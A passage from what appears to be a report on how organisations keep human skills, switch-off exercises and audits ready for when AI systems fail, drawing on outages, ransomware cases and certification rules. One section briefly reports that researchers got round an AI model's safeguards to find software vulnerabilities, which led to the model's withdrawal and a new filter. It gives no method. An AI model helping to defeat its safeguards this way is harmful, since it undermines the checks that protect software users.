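|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
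| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation keeps all its routine practice with the weakest checker, but with the best one it keeps none and does only a little training. When the best checker first fails, staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people with no training for the task would catch.

These managers foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors at the start of an interruption, compared with 50%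 for one that bears all of it.

A regulator that wants a service to stay safe during an outage therefore has to set a minimum level of skill, because it cannot rely on organisations to keep enough, even if it makes them pay for every mistake. In the simulation, requiring organisations to be able to catch at least half of all errors at any time adds about 15% to the costs of the one with the best checker, but nothing to the costs of the other two, which already have enough skill.

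These results depend on invented parameters, such as skill fading by 15% per period and a working checker having a 3% chance of failing in the next period. More fundamentally, the model treats people and the checker as substitutes. Some tools make experts more valuable, for instance by finding difficult cases that only an expert can settle, and the results might not hold for such tools. Gan and Gan propose testing the mechanism by giving a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly measuring how well each team works without it. Until someone runs such a study, the model is a plausible account of why organisations might let skills fade, but not evidence of how many do.

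The recovery in the table is also optimistic, because the simulation lets new training take effect after a single period. Training a radiologist or a loan officer takes much longer.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

If training takes time, an organisation needs enough skill at the start of an interruption to last until the training takes effect. Suppose it needs skill level R throughout the interruption and keeps a share q of its skill from one period to the next. Suppose also that training begun when the AI fails takes L periods to have any effect.

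An organisation that starts with a stock K has qK left after one period and q²K after two. At the last decision before the new training counts, it has q^(L−1) × K. That is the lowest point, so if the stock is sufficient then, it is sufficient throughout. The starting stock must therefore satisfy:

K ≥ R / q^(L−1)

If 90% of skill survives each period and training takes four periods to take effect, the organisation must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372, times the required level. If it starts with exactly the required level, skill falls to 90% of that level after one period, 81% after two and 72.9% after three. A promise to retrain staff does not improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect.

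The reserve needed rises quickly as training gets slower or skill fades faster. If training took eight periods instead of four, the organisation would need 2.09 times the required level. If training took four periods but only 80% of skill remained after each one, the organisation would need 1.95 times the required level.

The same arithmetic works for headcount if q includes people who leave. A service that needs 50 trained people, loses 10% of them each quarter and takes a year to train replacements has to start with 69. If five new people finished training every quarter, they would replace those who left, and the service could start with 50. A steady training programme can therefore replace most of the reserve, provided it is running before the AI fails.

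The rule may overstate what an organisation needs. Staff who do the work by hand during an outage are also practising, which might slow or reverse their loss of skill. If the outage is shorter than the training time, the reserve only has to last as long as the outage. But an organisation that relies on either point should have evidence for it, such as test results from before and after a period of manual work.

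### Testing people with planted errors

To apply the rule, an organisation has to measure skill. One method is to take already verified cases, plant errors in some of them, and ask staff to find the errors without the AI. The organisation needs to record both the hit rate (the share of faulty cases staff catch) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean cases they wrongly reject), because someone who rejected every case would have a perfect hit rate.

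The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 5% becomes −1.64. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 30% of the clean cases, while another catches 65% and rejects 5%. Their d′ scores are 1.37 and 2.03. The second reviewer is better at telling good work from bad, and the first catches more errors mostly because they reject work more readily.

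In an emergency, staff can still catch more errors by being more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when the best checker fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They would catch 50.6% if they accepted a rate of 20%, but they would also hold back four times as many good cases, which someone would then have to recheck.

A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases gives a rough measurement. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.64, with a standard error of about 0.25. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 2.93. That is about five standard errors higher, so the test can easily distinguish this reviewer from one who meets a 90% standard.

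The same test is far too small to show skill fading from one period to the next. At the rate of loss in the simulation, the reviewer's hit rate would fall from 50% to about 45% after a period without practice. That lowers d′ by about 0.12, less than half the standard error of a single test. After four periods without practice, the hit rate would be about 34%. Two tests of one person might still not show that decline clearly, but the average results of ten people would. Organisations should therefore use individual results to decide who is good enough for the fallback list, and team averages to see whether skill is declining.

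Adding clean cases is an easy way to improve the test, since nobody has to invent errors for them. With 400 clean cases instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16, but the test takes longer. At five minutes a case, 200 cases already take more than two working days, so an organisation might prefer to spread them over a year and mix them into ordinary work. Staff would then be less likely to concentrate harder than usual because they knew they were being tested. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before it reached a customer.

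The choice of errors matters as much as their number, because a test with planted errors measures only how well people find errors of that kind. The organisation should plant the kinds that would do the most harm, because an overall detection rate can hide serious misses, such as missed cancers. The test also needs to include cases like those staff would face in a real failure. If an AI system fails because customers have started sending in an unfamiliar kind of claim, a good score on familiar claims is weak evidence that staff can handle the new ones.

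Testing the same people with the AI on shows how well they use it. In the model, squared d′ values add up, so a reviewer with 2.7 and a checker with 6.3 should reach about 9.0 together. If they reach only 7, the two may rely on the same evidence, or the reviewer may be accepting the checker's answers without looking. In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. A single combined figure would look excellent even if staff had forgotten how to do the work. Liu and colleagues suggest regular unaided tasks, particularly for less experienced workers, to show whether AI is helping them learn or hiding that they haven't.

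### Practice rules in nuclear power and aviation

Some regulators already require people to practise skills they may need in an emergency. Under the US rules described by Gan and Gan, a nuclear reactor operator must perform the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep an active licence. The rules also require operators to pass an annual operating test and to practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. Anyone who works too few shifts must do the job under supervision for 40 hours before returning to normal duty.

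US airline pilots have a simpler rule, which requires at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This is easy to check, but it covers only the beginning and end of a flight. A pilot could meet it without navigating by hand or diagnosing a faulty instrument, which were the weakest skills in Casner's simulator.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted an increase in manual handling errors and urged airlines to include manual flying in normal flights and training. A working group of government and industry experts made a similar recommendation later that year. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand, and that it was poorly placed to determine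 how often they did so.

Some pilots also avoid practising manual flying because they are afraid of triggering alerts in the systems that monitor flight data, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Systems meant to make flying safer can therefore discourage pilots from practising a skill they need.

### Which rules would work in an office

The annual test would transfer most easily. A bank or insurer could turn its thousands of old cases with known outcomes into a low-cost simulator by removing the AI's output and planting errors. It would have to check that the files contain no other trace of the AI, such as a summary or a priority label.

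A minimum amount of practice would transfer too, but the organisation should count cases instead of shifts, because someone could spend a whole shift approving an AI's suggestions without deciding anything themselves. Software can record which cases a person decided before seeing the AI's answer, so an office has no excuse for the gap that the inspector general found in aviation. Since judgement seems to fade within months, the minimum should apply every quarter, and the annual test can show whether it is enough.

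Practice without AI may not be enough. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, but their detection rate fell. If the AI did cause the fall, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. This may be because a doctor who misses an adenoma on a day without AI usually never finds out. An office could do better by having staff decide a case first and then showing them the AI's answer. For some cases, it could also show them the eventual outcome, so that they don't learn to copy the AI's mistakes.

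Having the person decide first and the AI check the decision before it takes effect also protects customers and patients, because they get the benefit of both. Days without AI might leave some patients worse off, since the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. Deciding first takes longer, because the person has to work through the whole case. Managers would need to exempt these cases from productivity targets and keep mistakes made while practising out of performance reviews, or staff would have the same reason as pilots to avoid practising.

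The licence is harder to copy. A reactor operator who misses too many shifts loses the right to work unsupervised. Claims handlers don't have a licence that can be withdrawn, so the consequence would have to fall on their employer, which could no longer count anyone who had missed too much practice towards its fallback team. This would give the employer a direct interest in making time for practice.

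Supervised return also works only while someone is still qualified to supervise. A nuclear plant has other operators on shift every day, but in an office where AI has handled all the claims for three years, everyone may have lapsed. The organisation would then have to hire a supervisor from outside or bring back someone who has retired. An organisation that wants to use this rule has to start while it still has people who do the work well, and should stagger their practice and tests so that they don't all lapse together.

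## Exercises and real outages: what happens when the system is gone

By rehearsing the loss of an AI system, or by actually losing it, an organisation can find out whether enough people who can do the system's work would turn up at a bad time, find the records they need and keep going for three weeks. Tests of unaided skill show only whether individuals can do the work.

### Six ways to rehearse

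The table ranks six kinds of exercise by how much a good result proves. The staff time is for the invented insurer in the model clause, whose AI triages 6,000 claims a day. Without the AI, the insurer would need 50 handlers to decide the 1,500 urgent claims, and each handler costs about £220 a day.

| Exercise | What a good result proves | Staff time | Risk to customers | What it leaves untested |
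|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion: managers talk through an imaginary outage | Managers know the plan and who decides | 4 person-days | None | Whether anyone can do the work |
| Walk-through: staff go through each step of the plan without handling claims | Forms, passwords and phone numbers work | 10 person-days | None | Speed and accuracy |
| Simulation: handlers decide old claims without AI | Handlers are fast and accurate enough | 100 person-days for two days | Very low, from the work they leave undone | Live pressure, absent staff, new kinds of claim |
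| Parallel running: handlers decide today's claims unaided, but only the AI's decisions take effect | Handlers can cope with current claims | 500 person-days for ten days | Low | Whether other parts of the service need the AI |
| Live switch-off: the AI is off and the handlers' decisions take effect | The whole service can run without AI | 500 person-days for ten days, plus clearing the backlog | Delays and some wrong decisions | Surprise, longer outages, a failure across the sector |
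| Unannounced live switch-off: the same, but staff do not know the date | The service can run without AI on an ordinary day | The same, plus more disruption to other work | Highest | Longer outages, a failure across the sector |

A half-day discussion is worth holding because it can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the AI off. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) summarises nine meetings that Australia's prudential and markets regulators held with more than 380 organisations. It advises boards to treat it as a priority gap if managers would first debate key decisions, such as a shutdown, during an incident.

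Parallel running lets the insurer test how well its staff decide claims while customers still get the AI's decisions. But the AI also keeps supplying every other system. If the insurer's letters to customers take their wording from the AI's claim summaries, nobody will notice that dependence until the summaries stop. Handlers also know their decisions don't count, so they may work faster and less carefully than they would in a real outage.

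Live tests can do damage. *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an outage on 13 November 2026 at Workday, whose software runs payroll and staff records for other companies, locked out employees across about 11,500 businesses. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) explains that services at Workday's disaster recovery site had unexpectedly written to its live databases and left the data inconsistent. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) lists a disaster-recovery test among the causes of that week's outages. Switching off an AI system is simpler than starting up a second data centre, and the insurer can usually reverse it within minutes, but it should still check beforehand that its backup systems cannot write to live records.

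### Hospitals, a manufacturer and airports without their computers

Organisations have much more experience of losing ordinary computers than of losing AI. Hospitals are among the best-studied cases. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 reports of safety incidents and found 76 that described a problem while the electronic records were down. In 35 of the 76 (46%), the hospital either had no procedure for working without the system or had one that staff did not follow. Staff carried out the procedure successfully in only 21. Nearly half of the 76 incidents concerned laboratory orders and results.

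People file such reports when something has gone wrong or nearly has, so 46% is not the failure rate of downtime procedures in general. But hospitals expect their record systems to go down occasionally, if only for maintenance. A bank or insurer that has never worked without its AI has less reason to expect its staff to know the procedure.

Long outages can cause deaths. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) studied US hospitals hit by ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 25% in the first week. Among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four. The hospitals still had their doctors and nurses, but these staff had lost quick access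 to test results, drug records and each other's notes, so a fallback needs information as well as skilled people.

United Airlines had a milder version of this problem on 16 November 2026. Its pilots could still fly, but they lost access to take-off performance data, and hundreds of flights left late, according to IBTimes UK's *United Airlines Outage Disrupts Departing Flights Just Days After FAA Failure* (2026). A claims handler who cannot open a customer's policy likewise has the skills to do the job but not the information.

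Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees, suffered a ransomware attack in March 2019 that hit 22,000 computers at 170 sites. The BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019) describes staff running some production lines by hand, sometimes with help from retired workers, while many other lines stopped. According to the company's bulletins, its smelters kept producing at close to normal rates with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shapes was at about half its usual output a few days after the attack, and at 70 to 80% after a week. Smelters make much the same metal every day, whereas a plant that works to order needs to know what each customer wants before it can start.

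The retired workers could help because they had learned the job before it depended on computers. An insurer that automates claims handling in 2026 could also call on former handlers for a few years, but each year there would be fewer of them and they would be more out of practice.

In September 2025, ransomware disabled Collins Aerospace software that airlines use to share check-in desks and boarding gates. Staff at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports had to check in many passengers by hand. In Brussels, airlines cancelled 25 departures on the Saturday and 50 on the Sunday, and the airport then asked them to cancel almost 140 of the 276 planned for Monday. Manual check-in is easy but slow, and the airport had enough desks and staff only for the faster method. A weekend exercise would have ended before Monday, the day with the most planned cancellations. British Airways reportedly kept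 flying normally from Heathrow using a backup computer system, so a technical fallback worked better there than a manual one.

Sometimes the only safe fallback is to suspend the service. A telecommunications failure on 13 November 2026 destabilised 17 of the 22 centres that control US air traffic between airports, as EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for four hours, according to Goldstein. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

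### A switch-off exercise, step by step

The insurer should first test the service whose loss would hurt customers soonest, even if managers would prefer an easier one. It can limit the harm by switching the AI off for a random tenth of claims, or 600 a day, and having five handlers decide the 150 urgent ones. Each handler has as much work as in a full outage, but 90% of customers notice nothing, and the insurer can return the test claims to the AI at any time. The small scale is also a good answer to managers who point out that UK supervisors do not want tests to pose a material risk of disruption.

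A small exercise does not show whether the insurer could find 50 handlers at once, or whether its phone lines could take the extra calls. Once the small exercise has gone well, the insurer should switch off the AI for all claims for a day or two.

The organisers then write a scenario in which no AI is available for the task and nobody knows when it will return. Starting the exercise on a Friday evening tests more than starting it on a Monday morning. The organisers could also begin with a partial failure. ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) points out that an AI service may technically stay online while log-in, information retrieval or long-running tasks fail. In that version, the organisers would record how long staff take to notice the fault and start the fallback.

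The exercise must last long enough for a backlog and fatigue to show. With only 20 handlers, the insurer would end a two-day exercise with 1,800 urgent claims waiting. That is well within its tolerance, but the backlog would reach the limit three days later, so the insurer should also project how the backlog would grow.

Fatigue is harder to project from a short test. Suppose 50 handlers each decide 30 urgent claims a day in the first week, which is enough to keep up, but slow to an average of 27 in the second because some are tired or off sick. The backlog then grows by 150 claims a day and reaches the tolerance 30 days later. A two-day exercise would show no backlog, so two weeks is a sensible minimum for the small version, which few customers would notice.

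Before an exercise starts, the organisers have to block AI tools that staff might use without permission. When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in spring 2023, after an order from the data protection authority, many people found ways round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimate that the output of Italian software developers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for evading internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the developers had probably regained access to AI.

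IT staff can withdraw the handlers' access to the model, turn off the AI features in email, word processing and search, and block chatbot websites on the office network. They cannot block private phones, so the organisers should explain why using AI on one would spoil the result, and ask staff anonymously afterwards whether they did. They also need to ask any contractor that takes overflow work whether it uses the same model. A log of blocked attempts may reveal AI tools that the insurer had not listed.

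During the small version of the exercise, a copy of the AI can keep running where the handlers cannot see it. A supervisor compares its answers with theirs and steps in if they have put an urgent claim in the slow queue. In the full switch-off, the copy should be off too, because the insurer wants to find out what else stops working.

The insurer sets the stop conditions in advance. It might end the exercise if:

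- the urgent backlog reaches half its tolerance, scaled down for the small version;
- anyone in danger has waited more than two hours for a decision;
- errors in a daily sample pass a set limit;
- a real emergency, such as a storm, brings a surge of claims.

If any of the first three happens, the insurer has failed the exercise. A storm makes the result inconclusive, and the insurer should repeat the exercise within three months. Without this rule, managers could cancel any exercise that was going badly and never record a failure.

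Observers record the time from the switch-off to the first human decision, and how many people on the fallback list turned up. At the end of each day they count the claims decided, the claims waiting and the longest wait. Other staff recheck a sample of the decisions without knowing who made each one, and count missed urgent claims separately from minor mistakes. The insurer also needs figures on overtime and sick leave, and on how long it took to clear the backlog and update the records after the AI returned.

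If the insurer fails the exercise, the board should hear within a week how long the service would have lasted. The insurer can then train more people, simplify the work, or give the AI less of it. It may lower the promised minimum level only if customers could bear the result. The insurer should repeat the same scenario within three months, since passing an easier one would not show that it had fixed the problem. After a second failure, it should have to limit AI use for that service until it passes. Managers' bonuses should not depend on passing, because managers can strongly influence how hard the exercise is.

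### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's customers experienced something close to an unannounced switch-off in June 2026. The company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. That Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

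Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 pm Eastern time, but the next attempt, a minute later, failed. This was a little over four and a half hours after the order had reached Anthropic. The error message told users to switch to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. A person can do that, but an automated process set to call Fable 5 by name may stop until someone changes the name, so even switching between two models from the same company takes some preparation.

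There is little public evidence of what customers did next. Most probably switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which kept running and were the easiest alternative. They had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to dismiss staff or forget how to work without it. Anthropic thanks its users for bearing with the disruption, but does not say how many organisations were affected or how they coped. No documented case has emerged of an organisation giving the work back to people. Although the withdrawal is good evidence that a model can disappear within hours, we can learn almost nothing from it about whether organisations can fall back on people.

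The Mythos 5 partners probably lost more because, according to Anthropic, no other model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities as effectively. The government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, two weeks after the withdrawal. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing access for other partners in the United States and abroad. The next day, it announced that it had restored access to both models. An international company could not have assumed that all its offices would get Mythos 5 back at the same time.

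Fable 5 also came back with a new filter, which Anthropic had added to block the technique in the Amazon report. The filter blocks it more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for only part of their weekly allowance, and after 7 July they had to pay for it with credits. A customer that switched straight back without testing might have found the model less useful or more expensive than before.

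Perez points out that Anthropic's models returned in stages, based on evidence, and that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to bring it back. The technology journalist Slater-Robins (2026), in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, likewise asks how a business can tell whether a recovered AI system is fit to use again. An exercise should therefore include restoring the AI. Staff would test it on a sample of cases, and the named person from the model clause would decide whether to switch it back on.

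Italy's ban on ChatGPT provides better measurements of how people work after losing an AI tool. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used the ban to study Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work, according to *Beyond Code* (2025), and less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. However, users closed fewer issues, which are GitHub's records of bugs and other tasks.

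These results are reassuring about 2023, but ChatGPT was only four months old when it was banned, and other AI coding tools remained available. AI now does a far larger share of programming, and people who learned to program with it may never have worked without it. A ban today could do more harm, especially to less experienced users, who were better off without ChatGPT in 2023.

### Three suppliers fail on the same morning

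On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages. Anthropic reported errors from 6:23 am Pacific time and a fix at 9:16, according to IT Pro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. OpenAI's fault began at about 7:43 and ended at 9:15. xAI's Grok was out for 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. A company that moved its work from Claude to ChatGPT at 7 am would have lost ChatGPT too within 45 minutes.

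The causes are only partly known. Grok failed because of an outage at a Memphis data centre belonging to SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of one of SpaceX's data centres, so Anthropic and xAI may have shared a weakness. OpenAI blamed a routing error, while some users speculated that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that nobody has shown a common cause. It adds that separate failures at the same time create much the same problem for a company whose fallback is to switch supplier.

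The suppliers' records show how long each service was down, but not how much work their customers lost. An analyst quoted by IT Pro lists lost revenue and delayed decisions among the possible effects of such outages, but gives no figures. Most offices could probably have waited three hours, but the outage was a good reason to test the second supplier more carefully.

### When every firm needs the same help

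An exercise at one firm takes place while every other firm is working normally. Suppose ten insurers use the same AI. Each has 20 handlers and plans to hire 30 more if the AI fails, all from the same agency, which has 60 people. If one insurer runs an exercise, the agency sends 30 people and the insurer passes with 50 handlers. If all ten lose the AI on the same day, the agency can send each only six. With 26 handlers, an insurer decides 780 urgent claims a day, and its backlog reaches the tolerance of 4,500 after a little over six days, compared with five days if it had no agency staff.

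A second AI supplier might run out of capacity if a larger competitor's customers all switched to it within an hour. Microsoft's email outage in November 2026 shows how moving work to a backup can overload it. According to EconoTimes, an automatic switch sent traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging service, to a gateway that also handled email. The gateway had a hidden software defect and was already missing nearly 14% of its capacity. At the worst point, more than 80% of its servers were not responding, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

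An outage at one hospital can put pressure on others nearby. When ransomware hit a San Diego health system in May 2021, patients went elsewhere. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared activity at two nearby emergency departments in the four weeks before the attack and the four weeks after it began. Ambulance arrivals rose from 1,741 to 2,354, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360. Both departments' own computers worked throughout. If every hospital in the city had lost the same system, no unaffected department nearby could have taken the extra patients.

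A sector-wide exercise could find this kind of overlap cheaply. Each insurer would list the agencies and second suppliers in its plan, and how many people or how much capacity it expects from each. The regulator would add up the lists and ask the agency whether it has 300 handlers. This is only a discussion exercise, which ranks lowest in the table, but it would reveal overlap that no insurer could discover by switching off its own AI.

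### What sector-wide exercises include so far

Most sector-wide work on AI in the UK is about cyberattacks, including the two scenarios from the industry taskforce that the Bank of England supports. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank chairs jointly with the trade body UK Finance, issued further guidance on cyber security in June 2026. The FCA says the guidance contains 38 activities and 31 questions to help firms prepare for the most advanced AI.

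Breeden reports that the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA set up with industry, is studying the risks of many firms depending on the same AI model providers. Its findings, which were due in 2026, could help with planning for the loss of a supplier. A list of the models that several banks use for the same service would be a good starting point for an exercise in which all of those banks lose a model they share.

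UK supervisors already accept live tests of cyber security. In the CBEST programme, testers imitate attackers against firms' live systems, and supervisors publish the general lessons every year. A carefully limited AI switch-off need not be riskier, so supervisors could ask the largest banks for one without accepting more risk from a test than they do now.

The FCA, the Bank and the PRA have published examples of good practice in how systemically important firms and market infrastructures recover from cyberattacks, including how they build manual workarounds. The publication creates no new requirements. The examples are a useful guide to what is possible, but weak evidence of what an average insurer could do. A workaround for a cyberattack may also rely on AI that the attack has not affected.

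Australia's regulators have come closer to addressing shared suppliers. APRA and ASIC held meetings in June and July 2026 to discuss disruptions, without switching off any systems. Participants named AI model providers among the common dependencies that could turn one firm's problem into a disruption of the whole sector. They wanted firms to know how a disruption would spread and to prove that their fallbacks work at speed. APRA and ASIC list tested fallback arrangements as evidence that a firm is prepared.

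From 18 March 2027, UK financial firms will have to report operational incidents under new rules. The FCA expects the reports to show what harm incidents cause and how firms respond. If the reports also recorded whether an AI system had failed, and whether people or another model took over, supervisors would have the kind of figures that are missing for the June withdrawal.

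## What auditors can inspect, and what each kind of evidence proves

Auditors usually arrive months after an organisation has rehearsed working without its AI. They have to judge whether the fallback would work from the report of the exercise and conversations with a few people who took part. Some of this evidence is strong, but much of it is easy to stage.

### Designed, in place, working

An auditor needs a different check for each of three possible problems. The fallback plan may be inadequate even on paper. If the plan is sound, the organisation may never have carried it out. If it has, its people may still be unable to do the work.

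The invented insurer receives 1,500 urgent claims a day. If its plan relies on 20 handlers who can each decide 30 a day, an auditor can see from the plan alone that the design is wrong, because they would decide only 600. A plan with 50 handlers would be sound, but the auditor would have to check the payroll and rosters to find out whether those 50 people exist. Even if they do, they may not manage 30 claims a day without the AI. To find out whether they can, the auditor has to watch them try or see reliable records of a time when they did it.

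Checking the design takes an hour or two at a desk, while checking performance takes up dozens of people's working time. Auditors on a tight budget will be tempted to stop at the design, so an audit report ought to state whether they checked performance too. Otherwise "the fallback is adequate" might mean only that the plan looks workable.

An auditor who reads only documents can also underrate an organisation. Chambers, in *What the new Organisational Resilience Topical Requirement means for internal audit*, recalls leading the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, when the pandemic closed its exam centres. No plan on file covered this, but the staff knew the work well enough to move the exams online in five weeks.

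Overconfidence is probably the more common mistake. Chambers cites a 2026 survey of more than 500 managers by Optro, the audit software company that sponsored the article. Of those managers, 92% were confident that their organisation could meet its recovery targets, but only 39% had met their recovery time in their most significant disruption. The comparison is a little unfair because an organisation's worst disruption is a hard test, and Optro also gains if companies buy more auditing. But the gap is large enough to suggest that auditors should give little weight to managers' confidence.

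### How a certification audit runs

Certification bodies, the firms that issue ISO 22301 certificates, must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and accreditation bodies check that they do. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), from the accreditation body IAS, summarises the audit process.

The first audit has two stages. Stage 1 is mostly about the system's design. The auditors review the client's documents and scope, check whether it carries out internal audits and management reviews, and warn it about anything that could later become a nonconformity. In stage 2, they visit the site and use interviews, observation and records to evaluate whether the system is in place and effective.

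People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. The client must first correct any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan to do so. If the auditors grade a missing fallback as minor, the client could therefore be certified before it has one. Auditors may not suggest solutions, so they could record that the insurer has too few handlers but could not advise it to train 30 more.

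The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system, and do a fuller recertification audit in the third year. At each surveillance audit, they review the internal audits, the corrections made since the last visit and any changes.

The client agrees to the dates in advance, learns who the auditors will be and can object to them. A guide from the client normally accompanies each auditor. According to *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), used by a Philippine accreditation body, the guide may also arrange the interviews. These arrangements are reasonable on an ordinary visit, but they let managers schedule their best staff for the audit and choose who talks to the auditor.

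Certification bodies can also audit at short notice or unannounced, for example after a complaint or a change at the client. The checklist requires clients to report without delay anything that may affect their ability to meet the standard, such as major changes to their processes or key technical staff. If S:t Göran had held a certificate for breast screening, it would arguably have had to report replacing a radiologist with AI. The certification body could then have examined the fallback before the second readers lost their skill.

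### Few auditor days, and fewer after automation

Singapore's accreditation body requires the two stages of a continuity audit to take at least three auditor days in total for an organisation with up to 25 people, four for one with 26 to 175, and more than four for anything larger (SAC, 2020). A surveillance audit takes a third as long as the first audit, and a recertification audit two thirds.

An organisation with 150 people might therefore get four days, or about 32 hours, of audit time to cover every clause of the standard and every urgent activity. Its yearly surveillance audit would last a day and a half. Watching one person work without AI for two hours would take up a sixth of that visit. Auditors cannot sit through a two-week switch-off exercise in that time, so they will have to rely on records of it.

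Automation can further reduce the time auditors spend. IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023), a rulebook from the former international association of accreditation bodies, bases the length of an audit on the number of people it covers. A quality audit of a department with 170 people starts at eight days. If the department cuts its staff to 60, the audit starts at five. A high level of automation is also one of the grounds for a reduction of up to 30%, which could bring the audit down to as little as three and a half days.

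These IAF rules are not binding for continuity audits, though certification bodies may borrow from them, and SAC refers to them where they apply. But Singapore's minimum length for continuity audits also depends on headcount. An organisation that replaces staff with AI could therefore get a shorter audit when auditors need more time to check its fallback. Certification bodies can avoid this because ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires them to consider complexity, technology and risk when they set the length. They could add a day for each urgent activity that relies on AI.

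Customers see little of the result. They can ask whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the certification body needs the certified organisation's consent to disclose more. A health authority that wanted to know whether anyone had tested a hospital's second readers would have to ask the hospital for the audit report. That report will contain a statement that the auditors looked at only a sample.

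### How an internal audit runs

Internal auditors work to the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards. The IIA's draft *Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) outlines the process. The head of internal audit assesses the organisation's risks at least once a year and plans which audits to do. For each audit, the auditors assess the risks in more detail, set objectives and criteria, and write a programme of tests. They then collect evidence, report the results and check whether managers do what they agreed to. If the team lacks the knowledge it needs, it can hire outsiders, but its head remains responsible. The head must also tell the board if the team has too few resources.

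Internal auditors are better placed than certification auditors to find out whether a fallback works, because they aren't limited to a day and a half. They can visit on a Sunday, attend an entire exercise and return a month later. They can also recommend a solution, although managers may ignore it.

### The Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement

The IIA has begun to publish minimum requirements for auditing particular subjects. Its *Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement* (2026) came out on 30 April 2026 and takes effect on 30 April 2027. From then, auditors must use it whenever they give assurance (an independent conclusion that a board can rely on) on resilience. The IIA recommends it for advisory work but does not require it.

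The IIA's requirement on resilience lists 20 things that auditors must assess, grouped under governance, risk management and control processes. Auditors may leave some out if they record a good reason, and reviewers of their work will check that they followed the requirement. It applies only when auditors plan a resilience audit, are asked for one, or come across the subject during another audit, so it does not oblige a company to audit its resilience every year.

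The requirement's stated purpose is to assess "design and implementation". For the insurer, this means auditors must find out whether the plan for 50 handlers is sound and whether the insurer has put it into effect. They need not check for themselves whether the handlers can do the work, but they must assess whether management tests its arrangements.

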